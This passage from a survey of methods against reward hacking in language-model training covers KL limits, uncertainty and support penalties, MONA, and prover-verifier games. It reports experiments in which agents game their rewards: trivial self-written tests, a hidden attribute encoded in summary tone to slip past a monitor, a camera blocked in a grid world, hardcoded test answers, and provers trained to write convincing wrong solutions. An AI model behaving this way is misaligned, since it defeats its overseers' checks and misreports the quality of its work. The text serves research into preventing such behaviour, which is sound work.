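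Updating the reference policy after each stage of training weakens the limit on total distance. Suppose the overseer stays the same and each stage reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The first stage multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the resulting policy becomes the new reference, the second stage multiplies by the same factor again. After k stages the total factor is exp(k × score/β), the same as for a single stage with penalty strength β/k. Ten stages at β = 1 therefore move the policy as far from the original reference as one stage at β = 0.1, even though each stage stays close to its own reference.

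Gorbatovski and colleagues accept that their method relaxes the original constraint, but argue that distance does no harm if quality improves. Because GPT-4 judged quality in these tests, the results cannot show whether a policy had moved into a region where GPT-4 is also wrong. A developer who wants to keep the error bound would have to measure the overseer's error again on each new reference policy.

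### Distance from the overseer's own data

Even a fixed reference may be the wrong point from which to measure distance. The error bounds require measuring from the overseer's test distribution, while a KL penalty normally measures from the policy's starting point. The two can be far apart when developers use an off-the-shelf reward model. Huang and colleagues, for instance, used the same four reward models to judge outputs from four different language models.

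The limit is then too tight for some changes. If a policy learns to open every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference used once in a thousand answers, the KL divergence is 6.9. That is more than the 5.9 for selecting the best of 1,000 samples, yet the phrase may not affect the overseer's accuracy.

The limit is too loose in other directions. Suppose the reference policy answers in Welsh 1% of the time and the overseer's training data contains no Welsh. Raising the share of Welsh answers to 10% adds a KL divergence of only 0.14, but makes the overseer unreliable on a tenth of the outputs. As in Wahi's three-output example, no single distance limit can permit the harmless shift and block the harmful one, but a limit built from the overseer's training data could.

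### When the trusted policy is an imitation

A different objection applies even if the overseer's data and the starting policy match. Developers would ideally keep an AI system close to the behaviour of people they trust, but they cannot compute the probability that a person would take a given action, so they use a model trained to predict human behaviour instead. Cohen and colleagues argue that keeping the system close to this model does not ensure that it behaves like the people.

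Training a model to predict people ensures that it gives reasonable probability to whatever they do, but does much less to ensure that it gives zero probability to what they never do. Suppose people never take a certain action but the model gives it a 1% chance. The model is still a nearly perfect predictor, since the KL divergence of people from the model is only 0.01. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes does what they never would.

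An imitator has to leave such gaps in unfamiliar situations, where it lacks the evidence to rule actions out. Reinforcement learning can then find these actions and make them common. The main theorem in the paper by Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an account of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

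1. For each program that predicts the trusted people, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour.
2. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight.
3. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the second program keeps that share however much training data there is.
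4. Once the event happens, a policy can maximise reward from then on at a total KL cost of at most Δ bits.

If Δ is 30, for example, the distance from the trusted policy is about 21 nats, and it does not grow with episode length. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

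Another experiment tested for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral. Mixtral generated conversations between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning trained the teacher to elicit replies that a small sentiment classifier rated as positive. The untrained Mixtral was both the student and the reference policy. With a KL limit of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, after which the untrained Mixtral also assigned high probability to continued silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version.

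Making the conversations longer with the same total budget did not make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats it made silence more frequent. A per-token limit would therefore be falsely reassuring, and Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking the total. A 10-nat budget corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them.

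The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that reinforcement learning can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, while keeping the KL divergence small. It does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple to describe, and the failure was mild. The KL budgets were also loose by the standard of the coverage bound. A policy that uses its full budget of 10 nats has a coverage of at least 22,000, compared with 50 for a quantilizer with q = 0.02. A tighter limit would have made silence rarer, but the guarantee would still be relative to Mixtral's predictions, not to what teachers do.

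Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every still-plausible explanation of the trusted behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If three explanations put an action at 30%, 25% and 2%, the imitator gives it 2%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. An earlier theorem shows that requests for help become rare over time.

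Nobody has built this imitator at a useful scale, because the exact version would require an impossible amount of computation. A group of separately trained models could approximate the set of plausible explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, since it might omit the explanation that matters. They also expect the system to be less capable, because avoiding everything its demonstrators might never do also means avoiding some solutions no person would have thought of.

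## Penalising outputs the reward model is uncertain about

Some methods use the reward model's training data, its internal features or the agreement between several reward models to estimate where it is reliable, and penalise outputs outside that region. Unlike a limit on distance from the starting policy, this penalty depends on the reward model's estimated reliability. If the estimate is right, the policy can move far from its starting point, as long as its outputs stay within the reliable region.

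### Staying within the reward model's training data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), which defines the region one token at a time. A language model fitted to the reward model's training data estimates the probability of each possible next token, given the prompt and the response so far. A token is supported if its probability exceeds a small threshold (one in 10,000 in the main experiments), and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

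These estimates take little extra computation. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token layer with a scoring layer. Dai and colleagues kept both layers and trained them together, which barely affected the accuracy of the scores.

They also checked whether the reward model is more reliable on supported responses. They collected responses from a policy during ordinary reinforcement learning and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. In three training runs, the reward model agreed with a larger gold reward model on 72–76% of the pairs with supported responses and 58–62% of the pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued.

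BSPO uses this information to change how the training algorithm values tokens. The value of a token is the total reward the policy can expect after choosing it. The standard update, known as a *Bellman operator*, sets the value of choosing token a after text s to

value(s, a) = reward(s, a) + γ × average of value(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the text after token a is added, the average is over the policy's choices of the next token a′, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. BSPO applies this update only to supported tokens and gives every unsupported token the same very low value, −15 in the experiments.

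Suppose the policy can continue a response with X, Y or Z. The reward model would score the finished response 2 after X, 3 after Y and 9 after Z, but Z is unsupported. The standard update favours Z. BSPO assigns Z a value of −15 and leaves X and Y at 2 and 3, so the policy learns to choose Y.

X and Y keep those values only if the policy then chooses supported tokens. If it followed Y with an unsupported token 10% of the time, Y's value would fall to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−15) = 1.2, ignoring discounting, which is less than X's. As the policy stops choosing unsupported tokens, Y's value returns to 3. Dai and colleagues prove that once a policy uses only supported tokens, the modified and ordinary values of those tokens are identical. They also prove that exact updates keep improving the policy until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

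"Best" here means highest-scoring, so the theorem does not address errors inside the region, where the reward model was still wrong on about a quarter of pairs. BSPO's support condition is also too loose to set a useful limit on coverage. A 100-token response passes even if each token has a probability of only 1%, which gives the whole response a probability of 10^(−200).

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy and reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained on labels from an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Under BSPO the proxy and gold scores both rose throughout training, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. Dai and colleagues also trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty. These policies began to get worse at smaller KL divergences than BSPO reached without overoptimizing.

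In another test, GPT-4o stood in for human raters. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting policy.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 51% | 47% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53% | 52% |
| BSPO | 58% | 62% |

BSPO worked about equally well with thresholds from one in 10,000 to one in a million, but improved more slowly at one in 1,000 and one in 10 million. It does not address prompts unlike any in the training data, for which the reward model may be unable to judge any response.

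### Ensembles and lower-confidence scores

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same task with some variation, such as a different random seed. Members that fit the training data equally well can still score an unfamiliar output differently, so the spread of their scores is a possible measure of uncertainty. A *lower-confidence score* is the average score minus a multiple of the spread. Here is an example with five members and a multiple of 1:

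| Response | Members' scores | Average | Standard deviation | Lower-confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 5.1 |

A ranks first by average score, but B ranks first by the lower-confidence score. Using the lower-confidence score helps if the one member that gives A a low score has detected a flaw that the others miss. If the other four are right, using it rejects the better response.

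Some methods subtract a multiple of the variance instead, or use the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules and the plain average are all special or limiting cases of

−β × log(average of exp(−score/β))

The result approaches the average when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance of the scores. This shortcut can be very inaccurate for other distributions. With β = 0.25, the full formula gives response A a score of 2.4, whereas the shortcut gives −2, which is lower than any member's score.

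Small ensembles also measure the spread poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%. They add that a penalty is useful only if the spread tracks the size of the reward model's real errors, which ordinary training on comparisons does not ensure. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates an uncertainty estimate for each response. On three preference datasets, these estimates identified reliable scores better than earlier estimates did, but broader tests in reinforcement learning are left to future work.

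### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

Keeping several large reward models in memory during training is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single one. A reward model converts each prompt and response into a list of numerical features, e, and its score is a weighted sum of them. The training data determine a feature's weight precisely only if the feature appeared often enough. The uncertainty of a score is

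b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

The matrix M records how strongly each feature, and each pair of features, appeared in the training data, and b sets the confidence level. Suppose there are two features, and M has diagonal entries of 10,000 for the first and 4 for the second, with zeros elsewhere. A response with one unit of only the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.01b, while a response with one unit of only the second has 0.5b.

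The derivation assumes an infinitely wide neural network, so the formula is only approximate for real models. In simulations with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. On a summarisation task, the estimate tracked this gap better than an ensemble of three smaller reward models did.

The training method, AdvPO, finds the plausible set of feature weights that is worst for the policy as a whole, and trains the policy to do well under those weights. This is less pessimistic than penalising each response by its own uncertainty. Suppose one response has an unusual feature at +1 and another has it at −1. Separate penalties would lower both scores, but no single change in that feature's weight can lower both.

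AdvPO also compares the policy's score with that of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The penalty then depends on the distance between the policy's average features and the references' average features, so unusual responses can go unpenalised if their features cancel out in the average.

Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with other methods, with GPT-4 and human labellers judging the responses. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

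| Opponent | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| Reinforcement learning with reference responses | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning came from the reference responses. Its lead was far smaller when reinforcement learning also used them, and AdvPO without them lost to the full method as heavily as ordinary reinforcement learning did.

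*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty, but it takes the typical features from the starting policy's outputs instead of the reward model's training data. The penalty still limits distance from the starting policy, but measures it in the features that determine the score. A new opening phrase that barely affects those features would therefore add little to the penalty, even if it produced a large KL divergence.

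### Penalising novelty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adapted a technique that reinforcement-learning researchers use to encourage exploration. In the original technique, a network learns to predict some fixed features of the situations an agent encounters. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar situations, so the agent earns a bonus wherever the prediction error is large. Yu and colleagues turned this bonus into a penalty for best-of-N selection:

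1. Sample ordinary answers from the policy and record the reward model's internal features for each.
2. Train a small network to predict those features.
3. For each new candidate, measure the network's prediction error.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward model's score, and select the candidate with the highest result.

The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and the weak OASST reward model, with up to 512 samples. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K questions. Each cell below gives the peak accuracy over all sample sizes, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

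| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Novelty penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues contrast this with the chi-squared selection method, InferenceTimePessimism, which rarely beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

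On the two harder benchmarks, however, selecting the least novel answer worked better than combining novelty with the reward model's score. Even on GSM8K, selecting by novelty alone came within about a point of the combination. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical answers, without judging their quality. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think the missing format probably made the answer look novel, in which case a simple format check would also have caught it. The penalty would hurt performance on tasks where the best answers are unusual.

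The small network's capacity also has to be limited. Larger versions predicted the features more accurately, including for novel answers, and final accuracy fell from about 82% to 78–80%. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, final accuracy was at most 74.9%.

### When reward models agree and are wrong

All these methods assume that a reward model's errors occur where it appears uncertain. Ensembles are particularly vulnerable if this is false, because their members can share an error and so show no disagreement.

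In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data, but two with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs in best-of-16 selection more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed were more likely to overrate each other's choices.

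Varying the pretraining seed therefore produced better ensembles than varying only the fine-tuning seed. On a summarisation task, with a larger reward model as judge, the outputs selected by a pretraining-seed ensemble beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Every ensemble member shared some errors, even when the members were pretrained with different seeds. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against these ensembles, summaries doubled in length. About 50% of chat answers were formatted as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from the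 data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. Suppose each of J judges makes an error c that all of them share, plus an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared difference between a judge's score and the group's average. Adding judges reduces the effect of u but not of c, and c has no effect on disagreement. Consider two panels of four judges, each with a total error variance of 1:

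| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| Independent errors | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The panel whose judges disagree ten times as much has about a quarter of the error variance. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. If an output's quality were one point lower and every judge overrated it by one point more, the scores would be the same. Detecting the difference requires outside evidence, such as trusted labels.

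If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, a panel of J judges is worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab tested a panel of four reward models from three model families and found it was worth about 1.5 independent judges. They measured errors against another reward model, whose noise looks like an error that all four share, so the true figure could be higher.

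Replacing one reward model with this panel reduced the overrating of the selected answer by 33% for one generator and 46% for another. But the quality lost by not selecting the best candidate fell by only 10% and 16%. Another experiment compared ways of combining five reward models, with each method choosing among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K questions. Taking the plain average selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Taking the lowest score and applying an uncertainty penalty each did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. Only about 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so this was not a strong test of the penalty.

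*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging unbiased reward models reduces reward hacking, but notes that models fine-tuned from the same base often share mistakes that averaging cannot remove. More varied ensembles would therefore help.

Methods based on familiarity, such as BSPO and the novelty penalty, can flag an unusual output even if every reward model would approve it. But because they check outputs individually, they can miss a change in how often the policy uses a familiar format. For example, if 8% of the preference data used lists, these methods would probably pass every list even if the policy wrote lists half the time. A limit on distance would count this change, because moving from 8% to 50% adds about 0.6 to the KL divergence. Familiarity-based methods also don't protect against errors in the training labels.

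### Which methods allow more movement than a KL penalty

AdvPO keeps the KL penalty, and in the simulations it reached high gold scores at a small KL divergence, so it does not show that a policy can safely move further from the reference policy. Policies trained against ensembles generally earned more true reward at a given KL divergence than those trained against single reward models. But when Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, win rates still fell at high KL divergences.

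If there are no ties, choosing the best of 512 samples by any score produces the same KL divergence from the original policy, about 5.2, so the novelty penalty does not change it. The gain in accuracy on GSM8K therefore came entirely from choosing better samples. Yu and colleagues did not compare the method with KL-penalised training.

Two methods do support letting the policy move further from the reference policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic and then trains the policy with no KL penalty. The resulting policy performed well at a large KL divergence, whereas the same training with the original reward model led to reward hacking. BSPO has the most direct evidence, because Dai and colleagues compared it with a range of KL penalties and tracked the gold score at each distance. That comparison measured quality with a gold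 reward model, so it does not show that people would prefer the more distant policies. The test with GPT-4o as judge did not include a KL-penalised policy.

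## Limiting agents to plans and answers the overseer can follow

Restrictions applied to one output at a time can miss a harmful plan. An agent might take twenty actions, each close to what the reference policy would do, and still reach a result that its overseer misjudges. Developers can instead change the training reward so that an agent learns only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer, or so that a model learns to write answers that a weaker checker can verify. Neither approach requires measuring how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

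### Rewarding each step by its expected usefulness

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. A chatbot that agrees with a user's false belief hacks its reward in a single step. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two actions to get the high reward, as when an agent disables a sensor and later does something the sensor would have caught. These plans are harder to judge than single actions because there are more of them, their early steps can corrupt the evaluation of later ones, and they can lead to situations nobody has seen before.

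Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight, which widens as overseers improve. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method meant to keep the agent within that area, even if the overseer could not tell that the agent had left it.

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

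rᵢ + γ × rᵢ₊₁ + γ² × rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the final step)

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. Later rewards count towards earlier actions, so the agent learns to set up situations that pay off later, whether or not anyone understands why they do. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᵢ + Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

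An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that an agent in ordinary training discovers by trial and error which actions lead to reward later, whereas under MONA all the foresight comes from the overseer. The agent therefore learns a long plan only if the overseer recognises each step as useful.

The argument about incentives uses a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on until the last reward, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the paths stop at the current reward and approval,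 so the agent gains nothing from preparing a later hack, even if it knows how. It still gains from making its current action look better than it is, for example by misleading a human rater.

MONA can also do better than imitating people. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would collect after it. An agent trained with MONA then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over from there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a policy which does this at every step earns at least as much measured reward as the expert, provided that optimization is perfect and approval is accurate.

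### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings designed to make multi-step hacking easy to observe. In the first, the Google language model Gemini 1.5 Flash trained on 649 short Python problems. For each problem, it wrote ten test cases and then a program, and it was rewarded for the share of those tests that the program passed. A fixed copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered enough cases. This score had a tenth of the weight of the pass rate. Because Gemini already solved such problems well, the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

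Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward also counted towards the test-writing step. Suppose that ten varied tests and ten copies of one trivial test are all valid and correct, so that either set receives a reward of 0.1. If the program then passes 60% of the varied tests, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.7. If it passes all of the trivial ones, the step gets 1.1. MONA credits the step with 0.1 in both cases.

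After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent learned to exploit this. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher on the agent's own tests, while MONA scored higher on a separate set of high-quality tests.

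In this experiment, MONA removed the reward for poor test coverage but did not reward good coverage. The model wrote reasonable tests because it had started out doing so. MONA would have done little to correct a model that started out writing trivial tests.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone. The designers wanted the model to ignore one personal attribute, and a monitor penalised summaries that alluded to that attribute. In the synthetic data, the attribute predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored the attribute could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

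The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, yet the monitor hardly ever penalised it. It had learned to describe similar finances more or less favourably depending on the attribute, and to use that tone when making its decision. When the researchers changed only the attribute in the application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed close to 0.4 either way. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning the attribute earned reward. The ordinary agent still hid the attribute in the tone, so the reward for the later decision was enough to teach it the code.

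The third setting was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the intended solution earned slightly less than 1. An agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push both boxes in and earn almost 2. The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training and to push in one box under MONA. In a separate test, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent stopped doing so.

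The researchers also tested intermediate versions in the grid, in which training counts the rewards from the next few steps and relies on approval after that. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common, but they also helped the agent finish the task when the researchers added random noise to the approval. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons remained safe. To use this trade-off, a developer would need to know roughly how many steps the shortest hack takes, which is rarely possible in advance.

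The approval in the grid came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when the overseer knows what good behaviour looks like, but it is weaker evidence for cases where the overseer has to figure that out.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could improve its forecasts by checking what happens after an action. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of the attribute returned.

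They describe a range of ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The overseer judges whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally | The agent learns only plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can also learn plans the overseer can evaluate but not carry out |
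| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee that a hack will pay off and approve it for that reason |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

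Farquhar and colleagues expect that basing approval on the overseer's own prediction of an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they did this in their main language-model experiments. In the discussion below the blog post, Shah suggested relaxing this slightly for agents that operate a computer by letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens. This would prevent many simple mistakes.

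In practice, the overseer would often be a trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested such an overseer in the grid setting. One classifier estimated the probability that an action led to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it led to a hack. The difference between the two probabilities served as approval.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
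|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from the original researchers' released data, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The run with learned approval lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Training the classifiers also required examples labelled as hacks, but MONA is mainly meant to prevent hacks that nobody can recognise. Heath did not test approval based on running the task to its end, so the order in the table of approval sources remains mostly conjecture.

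### What MONA leaves open and what it gives up

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming setting, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. A separate penalty on long programs removed the incentive to do this. MONA therefore depends on choosing steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm. For a highly capable agent, the steps might have to be very small.

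Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. Steps that each look best to the overseer could happen to end in a hack. A model might also have picked up long-term goals from other parts of its training, and choose an action that commits it to pursuing them later. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks, but have no proof that rules them out.

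The main drawback is losing good plans that people would not foresee. The MONA paper gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer asked to predict its usefulness would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have found it very hard to learn.

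AlphaGo could safely pursue such moves because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, a plan that nobody understands may be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer cannot tell which. MONA gives up the discoveries to avoid the exploits, which is worthwhile only if exploits are likely or harmful enough to outweigh the lost discoveries.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that this was not yet the case and did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. They advised developers to watch for reward hacking and fix it as it appeared, except where a safety property was so important that even rare disguised failures would be intolerable. In those cases, training against an imperfect monitor could teach the agent to evade the monitor.

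### Answers that a weaker model can check

Even one step can be too hard to judge if it contains a long chain of reasoning. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this when they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems solely to get the final answer right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that these judges made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimized solutions.

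Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that a weaker model could check. The *prover* is the policy that writes solutions, and the *verifier* is a smaller model that scores them. A prover is *checkable* by a verifier if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model family could write.

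Both conditions are necessary, because a verifier could accept every correct solution by accepting everything, or be sound by rejecting everything. Soundness is much more demanding than accuracy on a fixed reference distribution, because it also covers the solutions a prover would write to fool the verifier. Real models cannot meet either condition perfectly, so the goal in the experiments was high acceptance of correct solutions and few errors under a limited set of attacks.

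The training loop adapts a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021:

1. Divide a set of problems with known answers into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover.
2. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its data are a balanced mix of both kinds, from the starting model and the provers of all earlier rounds.
3. Train the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the prompt randomly assigns it a role. A helpful prover has to write convincing correct solutions, and a sneaky prover has to write convincing incorrect ones.
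4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's data, return both models to their starting weights, and repeat.

The reward in the main experiments compares each solution's verifier score with the average for that problem and role. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if its correctness fits the role, and loses the same amount if it does not. Any other solution earns −1. For example, a helpful prover whose solution scores 2 above average earns 2 if the solution is correct and loses 2 if it is wrong. A correct solution that scores below average still earns −1, which discourages the prover from using methods the verifier cannot follow, even when they work.

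Unlike a debate, in which a judge hears both sides of an argument, this game shows the verifier one solution at a time.

### Robustness, legibility and lost accuracy

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked each verifier with new provers trained only to fool it. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fourth round.

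When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, probably because the verifier was too weak to follow the solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues add that poorly chosen training settings could also explain these failures.

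The benefits partly carried over to people. Contractors with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more quickly and accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. The sneaky prover's errors, however, became subtler. Contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, although that study was a pilot with design flaws. The human results therefore support completeness (people can recognise the helpful prover's good solutions) better than soundness (people can resist a model trained to mislead them).

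Training without assigned roles, with the verifier's score as the only reward, also made verifiers somewhat more robust. But in another flawed pilot study, this training did not significantly change how accurately people judged the solutions.

Training for legibility lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. They suspected that their method overstated it, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the verifier. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn the result into a clear solution. This would also avoid training the private reasoning itself, since such training might teach a model to conceal its intentions.

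The experiments used one fairly easy set of problems. The method also needs known answers for training, so using it on questions that nobody can answer would depend on the model still writing checkable solutions to them. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee put the suggestion into practice in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They trained a *solver*, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, only to answer correctly, then froze it. They trained a *translator*, based on the same model, to rewrite the solver's work for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer and present it convincingly. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. Training alternated between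 the translator and the verifier for eight rounds.

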